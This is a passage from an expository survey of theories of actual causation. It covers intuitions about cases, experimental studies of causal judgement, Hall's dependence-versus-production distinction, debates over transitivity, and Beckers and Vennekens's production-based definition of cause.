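Collins and colleagues reply to this kind of worry by distinguishing two projects. In "conceptual analysis", the goal is to explain how the ordinary concept of causation works, so the way people apply the concept to cases is the evidence, and a theory that conflicts with it is wrong. In "conceptual synthesis", the goal is to build a cleaner concept that will be useful in philosophy or science. Theorists may then depart from ordinary verdicts for a principled reason, but not wholesale, because the verdicts indicate where useful causal concepts are likely to be found.

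In *Intuitions and The Metaphysics of Causation*, Bernstein describes a theory unconstrained by judgments about cases, on which one event causes another if and only if both occur on a Thursday. The theory is simple and precise, but it is not about causation. Without some agreement about cases, we could not even say that two theories are rivals. Bernstein adds that philosophers often choose between equally simple and elegant theories by intuition anyway, and that they might as well do so openly.

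Neither reply covers the thousands of cases on which nobody has a view. Lewis held that when common sense gives a firm answer about a case that is not too far-fetched, a theory should agree with it, but where common sense is undecided, "theory may safely say what it likes". The unclear cases are "spoils to the victor", a phrase Lewis took from the philosopher David Armstrong, and the victor is whichever theory does best on the clear ones. The best theory could then decide the case of C's ten kilograms of pollutant. But this works only if the clear cases single out one best theory. Two definitions can agree about a dozen clear cases and disagree about thousands of others, and Lewis's policy would then let each decide the unclear cases its own way.

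Collins and colleagues have a different objection, which is that Lewis was supposed to be analysing the ordinary concept. Suppose someone defines "bald" as having fewer than 500 hairs. The definition is wrong because it settles every borderline case, and so can't explain why people find some cases borderline. Likewise, if people are unsure whether each of two rocks that strike together is a cause of the shattering, an analysis of the ordinary concept should explain why. They also think there are limits on how a theory may settle unclear cases. It might reasonably deny that Suzy's throw alone was a cause, but it shouldn't imply that the shattering had no causes at all.

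Paul and Hall later wrote a book on this middle course, *Causation*, which uses a set of examples as a guide. According to *The Landscape of Causation*, Max Kistler's review of the book, they defend testing theories by looking for counterexamples, but they also require a satisfactory account to allow that some causal intuitions may be mistaken. A conflict between a theory and an example is then a reason to look more closely.

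Examining an example more closely usually means asking why people reach a particular verdict about it. Lewis described a doctor who keeps a patient alive until 4:12, when the patient would otherwise have died at 4:08. He thought it absurd to conclude that the doctor caused the death, and used the case to argue that an event's exact time is not essential to it. Collins and colleagues think this is a bad example because it is easy to confuse "Did the doctor's action cause the death?" with "Did the doctor kill the patient?". The answer to the second question is plainly no, but the answer to the first is much less obvious once the two are separated.

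They similarly suggest that oxygen is a cause of a match's flame whether or not people mention it, and that people report only the causes that stand out. People who see someone strike a match say that the striking caused the flame, and rarely mention the oxygen. But they would mention it if somebody had pumped air into an airless room just before the match was struck.

These explanations are plausible, but each is a claim about how people think, and philosophers have mostly supported such claims by examining their own thinking. Bernstein argues that an analysis of a shared concept needs evidence from the people who share it, since otherwise it may describe only what one theorist thinks.

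### Rocks, trains and colliding balls

People tend to share philosophers' central verdict about late preemption. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first, people say that her throw caused the bottle to shatter and his did not. *Cause and Burn* reports this, citing work by Shultz, by Mandel, and by Walsh and Sloman. Collins and colleagues add that no redescription of the story will reverse this judgement.

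They contrast the rock-throwing case with one in which Suzy catches a ball on its way to a window, while Sally stands behind her, ready to catch it if she misses. If the storyteller stresses that Sally did nothing, it seems clear that Suzy saved the window. But if the storyteller describes Sally and the window together as a "protected window" that was never in danger, Suzy seems to have prevented nothing. McDermott's example of the cricket ball and the brick wall is of the same kind. Misjudging the rock-throwing case therefore counts much more heavily against a definition than misjudging the catch.

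Experiments have gone further by separating two things that usually occur together: whether the effect depended on the cause, and whether a physical process connected them. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2009 study by Chang that did this with a toy train and a house of cards. In some versions a person pushed the train, so force passed from the hand to the cards. In others the train was already moving, and the person opened a gate that would have stopped it. Chang also varied whether a second train was coming from the other side, which would have knocked the cards down anyway. Participants then judged whether the person's action was a cause of the collapse.

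Whether the person pushed the train or opened the gate made no difference to the ratings. Participants gave significantly higher ratings when the cards would have stayed up without the person's action than when the second train would have knocked them down anyway. The lower ratings suggest that people are less sure of causes in symmetric overdetermination than the usual verdict implies, though they don't show that people deny causation in these cases.

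Other studies suggest that people give more weight to the physical process than to dependence. In a series of experiments with adults and children from different cultures, Shultz (1982) found that a plausible mechanism strongly affected judgements, while information about dependence, such as the timing of events, had little effect. In six experiments, Walsh and Sloman (2011) compared cases where a continuous process linked cause to effect with cases where there was no such process but changing the cause still changed the effect. People preferred to speak of a cause when there was a mechanism. Mandel (2003) found that the question matters too. Participants asked what would have undone an outcome picked events that were necessary for it, whereas those asked to name causes picked events that were sufficient in the circumstances.

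Gerstenberg and colleagues tried to explain this mixed record with short films of colliding balls. They propose that people mentally simulate what would have happened without the candidate cause and compare it with what did happen. In a preliminary study, judgements about what caused the outcome very closely matched judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

Their first main experiment used pairs of films in which the balls did the same thing but would have done different things without the collision. For example, a scene might include a brick that no ball touches but that one ball would have hit if the other had not knocked it off course. Someone who attends only to the actual process should judge both films alike. Participants judged them very differently, which is strong evidence that people don't look only at what actually happened.

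In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded where people looked while judging whether one ball caused another to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. Participants looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the first. The surer they were that the outcome would have been different, the stronger their causal judgements.

Even here, dependence does not fully explain people's judgements. In the 2021 work's second main experiment, which had several candidate causes, participants' judgements reflected whether a ball made a difference to the outcome, whether it made a difference to *how* the outcome came about, whether it would have been sufficient by itself, and whether it would still have produced the outcome if conditions had been slightly different. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) extends the approach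 to omissions and to judgements of responsibility.

This may explain why researchers who ask about different stories get different answers, but it makes definitions hard to check against the data. The definitions in the literature give a yes-or-no answer to "Was this *a* cause?". Psychologists, as Gerstenberg and colleagues point out, are often more interested in what people call "the cause", and many collect ratings. A participant who gives a middling rating to a rock that struck at the same moment as another could mean that it was half a cause or that it was a cause but not the main one, or could simply be unsure.

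Causal judgements also depend on how people think about an event. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, varied whether participants saw events in terms of goals and functions or in terms of mechanisms. Participants relied on dependence and gave little weight to physical connections when they thought about goals, but considered both when they thought about mechanisms. Chang's participants were judging a person who acted on a train, so they may well have been thinking about what that person was trying to do. That would fit with the lack of any difference between pushing the train and opening the gate.

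### Wording and norms

Almost all of these studies use the verb "cause", and the results change with the verb. *Cause and Burn* compares sentences of the form "X caused Y to burn" with "X burned Y". When X is an omission, or removed something that would have stopped the fire, people often accept the first kind of sentence but tend to reject the second. For example, they may say that someone who failed to turn off an oven caused the dinner to burn, but not that the person burned it. So judgements that use ordinary verbs such as "burn" and "crack" seem to be more about a physical process, and those that use "cause" more about dependence.

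If people's verdicts about absences depend on the choice of verb, both sides of the dispute over examples have a problem, because a theorist who tests a definition on sentences with "cause" has tested it on only one part of everyday causal talk. The problem is much smaller for the rock-throwing example, because Suzy both caused the bottle to break and broke it.

The effect of norms is harder to set aside. In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both do, even though the receptionist has sent several emails reminding everyone of the rule. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to take an important message and has no pens left.

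Eighteen students in an introductory philosophy class rated two statements on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating was 2.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and −1.2 for the statement that the assistant did. The sample is small, but the difference is large. The case became the standard example for later research on norms and causation.

Causal models make it clear why the result is troublesome. If the desk runs out only because both people took a pen, the equation is:

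Problem = Smith and Assistant

Both variables are 1, and the problem depends on each, since setting either to 0 leaves a pen on the desk. Swapping the two variables leaves the equations and the context unchanged, so, as with the two rocks, no definition that takes only these as input can match the students' judgment. This time, describing the physical events in more detail will not help, because the difference between Smith and the assistant is that Smith broke a rule.

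Halpern, Hitchcock and others have therefore added information about what is normal to the model. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) traces this to Halpern and Pearl, who noted in 2005 that a causal model alone is not enough to determine causation. With this addition, a definition can rank Smith's action above the assistant's as a cause, because a world in which Smith obeys the rule is more normal than the actual one. The drawback is that the cause of the shortage now depends on the rules of the office.

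Whether a definition should accept that drawback depends on what the students were doing. Knobe considers the possibility that people try to judge causes as a scientist would, but that other factors, such as a wish to blame someone, distort their judgement. In that case the students made a mistake, which a definition can ignore. Knobe himself thinks moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand causation, so there is no separate, non-moral judgement for a definition to capture. *Two types of typicality* offers a third reading, that "caused", when said of a person, means something close to "was responsible for". If that is right, the students correctly answered a question about responsibility, and their answers are no evidence about the relation that Halpern and Pearl set out to define.

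The ratings fit all three readings, since each predicts that Smith will score higher. The same choice arises for omissions. Bernstein describes someone who promises to water a friend's plant and doesn't, so the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but experiments confirm that people blame only the broken promise for its death. Bernstein argues that the right treatment of such cases depends on the project. A theory of a causal relation that exists whatever people think can count the Queen's omission as a cause and leave something else to explain why nobody mentions it, but a theory of the ordinary concept cannot. Likewise, a definition for deciding who should apologise to the receptionist needs to include the rule about pens, while a definition for working out why the desk was empty can leave it out, although it will then disagree with the students'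 judgments.

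## Principles of causation that conflict with one another

Instead of collecting verdicts about examples, one can start from general claims about causation and ask whether they can all be true. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), does this with five claims, which he calls theses:

- **Dependence.** If an event e would not have happened without a separate event c, then c is a cause of e.
- **Transitivity.** If c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e.
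- **Locality.** An unbroken sequence of causes and effects, continuous in space and time, connects every cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness.** What causes what within a process depends only on the laws of nature and on the events in the process, not on its surroundings.
- **Omissions.** The failure of an event to happen can be a cause or an effect.

Each of these principles looks reasonable, and a definition built on Dependence can use Transitivity, Intrinsicness and Locality to help with preemption. Lewis's chains rely on Transitivity to make Trainee's shot a cause. His quasi-dependence relies on Intrinsicness, since it treats Suzy's throw the same way whether or not Billy is nearby. One could instead appeal to Locality, because a continuous sequence of causes runs from Suzy's hand to the broken bottle but none runs from Billy's. Hall argues that Dependence and Omissions each conflict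 with all three of these principles.

### Double prevention

In Hall's story, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy flies a fighter as her only escort. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot while Suzy is hundreds of miles away and unaware of the fight. She bombs her target as planned, but the enemy pilot would have shot her down first if Billy had not fired. This is a case of **double prevention**, because Billy's shot prevented an attack that would have prevented the bombing.

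Let Billy be 1 if he shoots Enemy down, and Suzy be 1 if she sets out on her mission:

Attack = not Billy  
Bombing = Suzy and not Attack

Both pilots do their part, so Attack is 0 and Bombing is 1. Setting Billy to 0 makes Attack 1 and Bombing 0. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so by the Dependence principle, the shot is a cause. When Hall asked people about this informally, their answers varied a good deal, so he looks at what else would follow if the shot were a cause.

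Transitivity gives the clearest trouble. Enemy was in the air that day only because his alarm clock had woken him, and Billy would not have fired if Enemy had stayed in bed. With Clock equal to 1 if the alarm rings, the equations become:

Billy = Clock  
Attack = Clock and not Billy  
Bombing = Suzy and not Attack

The contradiction with common sense takes three steps.

1. Setting Clock to 0 makes Billy 0. By Dependence, the alarm caused Billy's shot.
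2. Setting Billy to 0 while Clock stays at 1 makes Attack 1 and Bombing 0. By Dependence, Billy's shot caused the bombing.
3. By Transitivity, the alarm caused the bombing.

But the alarm did not make Suzy any safer, because an attack requires Clock to be 1 and Billy to be 0, and Billy always has the same value as Clock unless somebody intervenes. The alarm put Enemy where he could threaten Suzy, but also where Billy could shoot him. In another of Hall's examples, Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, trips over a tree root and arrives too late. The window would have survived if he had not tripped, and he would not have tripped if he had not run. Dependence and Transitivity together imply that his running was a cause of the window's breaking.

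The conflict with Locality comes from the distance between the two planes. Billy's shot leads to bullets, an explosion and falling wreckage, none of which comes near Suzy. Hall argues that adding Enemy's failures to fly on, find her and fire does not extend the sequence to her. Even if these failures have locations, he says, they are in the places where Enemy *would* have been. If Suzy would have swerved to escape him, those places need not lie on the route she actually flew.

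Billy's shot would then have acted on the bombing at a distance and across a gap in time. It ought to be remarkable for the laws of nature to allow action at a distance, but double prevention is possible even among perfectly elastic balls, where one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. Hall grants that Dependence does not quite contradict Locality, but he thinks both can hold only under trivial laws, such as a law that nothing ever changes.

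To show the conflict with Intrinsicness, Hall first makes that thesis more exact. It concerns an effect together with all its causes back to some earlier time. If an exactly similar set of events happens elsewhere under the same laws, the events that correspond to the causes are causes there too. Suppose that when Billy fired, Enemy had no plans to attack anyone and was waiting for orders by radio. Without Billy's shot, Enemy's base would have ordered him to shoot down the nearest suitable target, Suzy, in one version of the story, and to return home in another. Because Billy fired, the base sends no order in either version.

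Suzy's flight, Billy's shot, the bullets and the explosion can be exactly alike in the two versions. Yet the bombing depends on Billy's shot only in the first, because in the second Enemy was never going to attack. To keep both Dependence and Intrinsicness, one has to count the intentions of Enemy's superiors among the causes in the first version. Their readiness to have Suzy shot down would then be a cause of her success, which Hall calls "ridiculous".

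The principle Omissions leads to the same three conflicts, and the one with Transitivity is again the easiest to see. Suppose Enemy's superiors had no interest in Suzy until Billy shot Enemy down. Outraged, they order any available fighter to go after her, but Enemy's had been the only one in the area. If omissions can be causes, Enemy's absence is a cause of the bombing, since he would have obeyed the order. Billy's shot caused that absence, so by Transitivity it caused the bombing, although it only provoked a threat and removed the one pilot who could have carried it out.

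### Dependence and production

Hall keeps all five theses by concluding that they describe two different relations, both of which we call causation. One is plain counterfactual dependence, of which Dependence and Omissions are true. He calls the other **production**, which is what we have in mind when we say that one event helped to generate or bring about another. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production.

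Production and dependence usually occur together, which would explain why nobody had separated them. In late preemption, Suzy's throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on the throw. In double prevention, the bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not produce it. Hall also uses the distinction to explain why people resist saying that rain caused a forest fire that it only delayed. The later fire depends on the rain, because without the rain an earlier fire would have burned the timber, but the rain did not help produce the fire.

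Dependence needs no further definition, and for production Hall offers one that he describes as speculative. He calls a set of events at one time *minimally sufficient* for a later event if, by the laws of nature, those events would have led to it even if nothing else had happened at that time, and no smaller part of the set would have done so. In simple circumstances, exactly one such set exists at each moment before the effect, and its members are the producers. Billy's shot at Enemy does not belong to any such set, because the bombing would still have happened if nothing had been going on except Suzy's flight and the continued existence of her target.

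When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at the bottle, the circumstances are not simple, because each throw is sufficient by itself to break it. Hall reasons much as Lewis did with quasi-dependence. Suzy's throw would have been a producer if Billy had not thrown, and the actual sequence matches the one that would have occurred, so her throw is a producer here too. The match can't be perfect, since Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. Hall leaves open how close a match has to be.

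Dependence and production also seem to matter for different purposes. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and you play so badly that it will certainly win if you sit out and probably lose if you play. You should obviously sit out, even though you would help produce a win only by playing, so the decision depends on how your choice affects the result. Production, however, seems to be involved in what makes an electron now the same electron as one a moment ago. If the earlier electron had merely prevented something from preventing the later one, they would be two electrons.

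One objection is that it is extravagant to posit two concepts of causation when one might be enough. Hall replies that it makes sense to look for a single concept first, as one might look for lost keys first where the light is good, but that this is no reason to believe the keys are there. He concedes more to the objection that his argument does not show that there are exactly two relations. It shows that Dependence and Omissions each conflict with the other three theses, which leaves room for a messier division, and he adopts the division into two only as a working hypothesis.

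Some cases also involve neither dependence nor production. If Suzy has a second escort who would have shot Enemy down had Billy not done so, the bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still does not produce it. Many people would nonetheless give Billy some of the credit. Hardly anyone would if an impenetrable shield around Suzy's plane replaced the second escort. Hall tentatively suggests that people who credit Billy are holding fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition formalizes this kind of reasoning.

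### The AND gate

The more serious difficulty, which Hall raised himself, concerns how much detail a description contains. Suppose that E fires only when C and D both fire:

E = C and D

If both fire, each seems to help produce the firing of E. Now suppose that a closer look reveals another neuron, B, which can block E. C stimulates both E and B, and D stops B from firing:

E = C and not B  
B = C and not D

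With C and D both equal to 1, B is 0 and E is 1. Substituting the equation for B into the equation for E gives E = C and not (C and not D), which simplifies to E = C and D, so the two descriptions give the same value of E for every combination of C and D. But in the more detailed one, D only prevents B from preventing E. This is double prevention, so D is no longer a producer.

Hall answered in 2004 that causal judgements are relative to a level of description, and that either verdict can be right in its own context. This is awkward for a theory that makes production and dependence fundamentally different, because any familiar example of production might turn out, on closer inspection, to contain a double prevention. Then either we were wrong to call it production, or the difference between the two relations depends partly on how we describe things.

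Hall later gave up the two-concept view, and the AND gate shows why it was hard to keep. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) proposes a new theory and focuses on a different distinction, between the default state of an object or system and a departure from that state. He argues that the standard structural-equations accounts fail because they omit this distinction. It would help, for instance, with the two simultaneous rocks and the unnecessary antidote, which have the same equations, because a flying rock is a departure from the default and the absence of poison from a cup of coffee is not.

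In *Structural Equations and Causation*, a reply with the same main title, Hitchcock (2009) defends the structural-equation accounts and gives six counterexamples to the new theory. The idea of defaults has survived, and Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, thinks a theory of causation must include something like it. Others still work with production. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* accepts that production varies with the choice of model and concludes that it is sufficient but not necessary for causation. Andreas and Guenther offer a single analysis meant to cover both preemption and double prevention, whereas Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, still finds several useful concepts of causation and no complete analysis.

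### Whether to keep transitivity

The boulder that makes a hiker duck shows how much depends on which thesis one blames. In equations:

Duck = Boulder  
Hit = Boulder and not Duck  
Survival = not Hit

This example has the same structure as the alarm clock example, with the boulder in place of the alarm, ducking in place of Billy's shot, and the hit in place of the attack.

Hall had already defended transitivity in *Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (2000). His approach rejects the step from ducking to survival, which is double prevention. Survival depends on ducking, but ducking does not *produce* survival, so there is no chain of production for Transitivity to extend. This implies that ducking did not cause the hiker's survival in the transitive sense of "cause", which is counterintuitive.

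Denying Dependence also doesn't resolve some other examples. In one from Michael McDermott, a right-handed terrorist is about to push a detonator button when a dog bites his right hand. He pushes it with his left hand instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to push with his left hand, and that push caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. Neither link involves double prevention. Hall acknowledges that denying Dependence doesn't resolve every such example, but maintains that they are only apparent counterexamples to transitivity.

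A defender of transitivity could say that the bite caused the push to be *left-handed*, while the explosion needed only a push, so the two links do not share a middle event. But the same reasoning would break the chain that Lewis wanted transitivity for, since one could say that Trainee's shot caused the bullet to be *Trainee's*, while Victim's death needed only a bullet. To avoid this, the defender has to count left-handed and right-handed pushes as one event done in two ways, but bullets from two guns as two events.

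Hitchcock thinks it simpler to give up transitivity. In most cases where c causes d and d causes e, he points out, e also depends directly on c, so dependence alone explains why c is a cause. Transitivity is needed only in unusual cases such as preemption, and there it gives an implausible picture of how people judge. To find the chain from Trainee's shot to Victim's death, one has to imagine the bullet vanishing in mid-air while Supervisor still holds fire. Few people would do that, yet everyone sees that the shot killed Victim. In the boulder and dog-bite cases, the stories mention the middle event and the chain is easy to follow, yet people see no causation.

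Hitchcock therefore replaces the chain with what he calls an active route. He tests for one by removing Trainee's shot while holding Supervisor at 0, as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition does, and so counts the shot as a cause. By the same test, the boulder is not a cause of survival. The hiker can die only if there is a boulder, so without it the hiker lives, whatever else is held fixed. Nor is the bite a cause of the explosion, because the bomb explodes without it, whether one lets the terrorist use his right hand or holds fixed that he used his left.

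Giving up transitivity also makes historical explanation harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that historians explain an event by tracing it back through several causal links and holding the first event responsible for the last. Without transitivity, a historian who has established every link still has to show that the first event caused the last. Giving up transitivity doesn't settle the railway switch case either, because Hitchcock's test, like the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, counts the flip as a cause in the model with two tracks. Hitchcock argues that nothing independent supports transitivity once there is another way to handle preemption, but he does not claim to have refuted it.

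Each of the five theses looks acceptable on its own, and only deriving their joint consequences shows that no single relation can satisfy them all. Anyone who proposes principles for causation therefore has to check that they are consistent and, if they are not, say which one to drop and why. Beckers and Vennekens's first two principles are that dependence is sufficient for causation and that a cause must contribute to its effect, and they prove that these two are consistent with each other. They also use a notion of production broad enough to include double prevention, add a principle of asymmetry between an event and its absence, and leave transitivity to a separate paper.

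## A definition built from four principles

Beckers and Vennekens begin with one sufficient condition for causation and one necessary condition, then use further principles to settle the cases that meet only the necessary one. Each principle comes with a formal version and a short story, nearly always about Suzy, Billy and a bottle. Someone who disagrees with how the definition classifies a case can then trace the result to a principle and argue about that instead.

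Beckers and Vennekens use variables with only two values, although their definitions extend to variables with more. They let facts with either value be causes or effects, so Billy's not throwing is as much a candidate as Suzy's throwing. Below, C stands for a fact such as ST = 1 or BT = 0, and not-C for the same variable having its other value.

### Dependence and contribution

The sufficient condition is counterfactual dependence.

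**Dependence.** If E depends on C in a causal setting, then C is a cause of E in that setting.

The story in which only Suzy throws motivates this principle. Beckers and Vennekens give no further argument for it, and adopt it from others in Lewis's tradition.

For the necessary condition they turn to the two rocks that strike together. The shattering depends on neither throw, yet each throw did something towards it, and the task is to say exactly what. Call a set of facts *sufficient* for E when the equation for E's variable gives the right value whenever those facts hold, whatever values the other variables take. With BS = ST or BT, the set {ST = 1} is sufficient for BS = 1, and {ST = 0, BT = 0} is sufficient for BS = 0. Then C *directly contributes* to E when there is a set of facts, called a witness, such that:

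- C belongs to the set, and everything in the set is true in the actual story;
- the set is sufficient for E;
- the set without C is not sufficient for E.

When both children throw, {BT = 1} is a witness for Billy's throw, because it guarantees that the bottle breaks and the empty set does not. {ST = 1} is a witness for Suzy's throw for the same reason. When only Suzy throws, Billy's not throwing has no witness. {BT = 0} doesn't guarantee that the bottle breaks. {ST = 1, BT = 0} does, but {ST = 1} is enough without BT = 0. A witness can also need several members. The receptionist ran out of pens only because Professor Smith and the assistant each took one, so the witness needs both facts.

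One event contributes to another if a chain of direct contributions connects them. In the story of the assassins, Trainee's shot contributes to the bullet being in the air, which contributes to Victim's death. Contribution is the definition's necessary condition for causation. Beckers later showed that this relation already existed in legal theory under another name.

**Contributing.** If C is a cause of E in a causal setting, then C contributes to E in that setting.

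At the time, Beckers and Vennekens believed that the leading rival definitions obeyed this principle too, as long as variables had only two values. Beckers later found an exception, which fits the story of the prisoner with one change. As before, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. But now C shoots only because B does not:

D = (A and B) or C  
C = not B

Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, loading the gun is a cause of death here, although the definition was revised to avoid that verdict in the original story. If B had shot, C would not have, and the death would have depended on whether A had loaded the gun. Contributing excludes the loading because it is not a necessary part of any sufficient set of actual facts. C's shot is sufficient without it, and a loaded gun does not guarantee the death if nobody fires it.

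Together, Dependence and Contributing settle most everyday cases. They leave open cases where C contributes to E but E does not depend on C. All six candidate causes in the four stories of overdetermination, preemption and the switch are of this kind.

### Production and the order of events

If contribution were enough for causation, Billy's throw would be a cause in late preemption, where his rock arrives after Suzy's has broken the bottle. Beckers and Vennekens model the story with SA and BA for the arrival of each rock at the place where the bottle stands:

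BS = SA or BA  
SA = ST  
BA = BT

The model treats the two children alike. Both rocks arrive, so both throws contribute. The difference is that Billy's rock arrived too late, and Beckers and Vennekens add this information outside the equations. They use a *timing*, which assigns every fact in the story a whole number for the moment it became true. The numbers below are only an illustration, since only their order matters.

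| Fact | Suzy's rock arrives first | The rocks arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| ST = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BT = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SA = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| BS = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| BA = 1 | 4 | 3 |

A timing makes sense only if no event happens before the facts already in place are sufficient for it, though an event may happen later. Absences are harder to time, because it is odd to ask *when* Billy did not throw. Beckers and Vennekens take what they call a pragmatic view and give an absence the time of the last event needed to make it certain. If some background event kept Billy from throwing, his not throwing and his rock's not arriving both have the time of that event.

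C *directly produces* E when C directly contributes to E with a witness whose facts all became true no later than E. C *produces* E when a chain of direct producers leads from C to E. When Suzy's rock arrives first, the chain from ST = 1 through SA = 1 to BS = 1 meets the timing condition, so her throw produces the shattering. Billy's throw can contribute only through BA = 1, which becomes true at moment 4, after the bottle breaks at moment 3. His throw therefore contributes to the shattering without producing it, and Beckers and Vennekens call such a contributor *preempted*.

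**Preemption.** If C is a cause of E, then C is not preempted for E.

Together with Contributing, this means that every cause of E produces E. Beckers and Vennekens support it with the old principle that causes do not come after their effects, which they think everybody accepts. They had already relied on that principle in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, which described stories as sequences of causal laws that take effect one after another, each with some probability, and ignored any law that took effect after the outcome. Keeping the timing separate from the variables also helps with absences, such as the unnecessary antidote, where there is no obvious variable like "Billy's rock hits".

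They borrow the word "production" from Hall but let the chain run through absences, which solves Hall's puzzle about the AND gate. In that puzzle, E = C and D turned out on closer inspection to be E = C and not B, with B = C and not D. In the finer description, D = 1 is sufficient for B = 0, and B = 0 is a necessary member of {C = 1, B = 0}, which is sufficient for E = 1. So D produces E in both descriptions. But Billy's shooting down a distant enemy fighter now produces Suzy's bombing raid, so production no longer has the connection in space and time that Hall wanted from it. The main feature it keeps from Hall's concept is transitivity, which holds by construction.

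### Asymmetry and the switch

The railway switch example shows that production isn't sufficient for causation either. Flipping the switch sent the train down the left-hand track, which took it to its destination, so the flip produced the arrival. The flip didn't delay the train, so timing can't explain why the flip isn't a cause.

In *Causes As Difference-Makers*, Sartorio (2005) pointed out that failing to flip the switch would have made no more difference to the train's arrival than flipping it did. Sartorio writes that the flip "only helps to determine the route that the train takes". Sartorio draws a general requirement on causes from this, which Beckers and Vennekens adopt as their last principle.

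**Asymmetry.** If C is a cause of E, then not-C would not have been a cause of E if C had been absent.

This is a weaker form of difference-making than dependence, because the effect could still occur without the cause, as long as the cause's absence wouldn't have caused it. If flipping the switch caused the arrival, then by the same reasoning not flipping it would have caused the arrival by way of the right-hand track. Asymmetry rules out saying both, and the two tracks are alike, so there is no reason to favour one. Neither flipping the switch nor leaving it alone is therefore a cause. On the view that only events can be causes, the principle holds trivially, because not flipping a switch is not an event.

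Linguistic evidence supports the difference-making principle. In *Unraveling Sartorio's Difference-Making Principle*, McHugh considers a case where Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. "Suzy not throwing her rock caused the bottle to break" sounds false, so the principle allows her actual throw to be a cause, though it rules out the switch. Andreas and Guenther define causation quite differently, but they also had to add a condition of weak difference-making to handle certain switches.

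### From dependence to the definition

Production can now describe dependence itself. Theorem 1 of Beckers and Vennekens holds for any valid timing, and it states that E depends on C if and only if

1. C produces E in the actual story, and
2. not-C produces not-E in the story where an intervention prevents C.

One direction follows because a fact can only produce something that holds. If not-C produces not-E, then E does not hold without C, so E depends on C. For the other direction, suppose that E depends on C. We can then search backwards from E for its producers.

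- Take the facts in place at the first moment when they are sufficient for E, and discard them one at a time until every remaining fact is necessary. Each fact that is left directly produces E.
- Without C, E does not hold. But the remaining facts guarantee E, so at least one of them must also fail to hold without C. It can't be a background fact, since the intervention leaves those alone. Call it D.
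- If D is C, the search is over. If not, D is itself something that holds with C and fails without it, so the same two steps apply to D and find one of D's producers that fails without C.
- The model has finitely many variables and no loops, so the search has to stop, and it can stop only at C. The facts it passed through form a chain of production from C to E.

In the story without C, the same search starts from not-E and leads back to not-C. In the simplest story, where only Suzy throws, the search leads from the broken bottle back to the rock's arrival, then to her throw.

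Dependence is therefore a combination of two productions, and it is too strong a requirement for causation. Every cause has to produce its effect, so the requirement that C produced E must stay. The excess lies in requiring that not-C would have produced not-E. With two rocks in the air, Suzy's not throwing can't produce an unbroken bottle. Beckers and Vennekens replace that requirement with what Asymmetry suggests, namely that not-C would not have produced E. This gives their definition:

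**C is an actual cause of E if C produced E, and not-C would not have produced E in the story where an intervention prevents C.**

When a variable has more than two values, at least one alternative value must fail to produce the effect. The story without C also needs a timing. Everything before C keeps its actual time, not-C takes C's time, and the other times are left open. Not-C counts as a producer of E if it produces E under at least one valid choice of the open times, so a contributor counts as a producer unless it comes too late under every valid choice.

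The table applies the definition to the six candidates, with the symmetric model for the rocks and with backups that never fail.

| Story | Candidate cause | Did it produce the effect? | Would its absence have produced the effect? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric overdetermination | Suzy's throw | yes | no | cause |
| Symmetric overdetermination | Billy's throw | yes | no | cause |
| Late preemption | Suzy's throw | yes | no | cause |
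| Late preemption | Billy's throw | no | no | not a cause |
| Switch | flipping the switch | yes | yes | not a cause |
| Early preemption | Trainee's shot | yes | yes | not a cause |

In late preemption, Suzy's throw produced the shattering by way of her rock's arrival. Had she not thrown, her rock would not have arrived (SA = 0), but her not throwing would have had no further influence, because SA = 0 is never a necessary part of a set that guarantees a broken bottle. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, and Suzy's inaction would not have contributed. So the definition makes her throw a cause even though the bottle breaks either way.

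This result depends on the symmetric model. Halpern and Pearl's equations imply that Suzy's not throwing would help to produce the shattering, which is one reason Beckers and Vennekens reject their equations. Beckers confirms that, with Halpern and Pearl's equations, the definition without timing wrongly denies that Suzy's throw was a cause. Adding timing makes no difference, because her not throwing would come before Billy's hit. Anyone who accepts those equations therefore can't use the definition.

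#### How far the principles determine the definition

The four principles do not require the last step, though Beckers and Vennekens rightly call it "straightforward and natural". Plain counterfactual dependence also satisfies all four. It satisfies Dependence by definition, Contributing and Preemption by Theorem 1, and Asymmetry because, without C, there is no E for not-C to cause. The reason to reject it comes from an example, in which each of two simultaneous rocks is judged to be a cause.

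Asymmetry forbids calling both C and not-C causes of E, each in its own scenario, but allows calling one of them a cause. The definition is stricter and counts neither as a cause whenever both would produce E. *An Analysis of Difference-Making* (McHugh 2024) helps to show how much choice there is. It counts a relation as difference-making if, whenever the relation holds between A and B, something is true of A's presence that is not true in the same way of A's absence. McHugh proves that, under modest assumptions about conditionals, this requirement is equivalent to Sartorio's. The definition of Beckers and Vennekens meets it, but so do Lewis's causal dependence and raising the probability of an effect. Sartorio's requirement therefore leaves open which difference a cause must make, and Beckers and Vennekens choose production.

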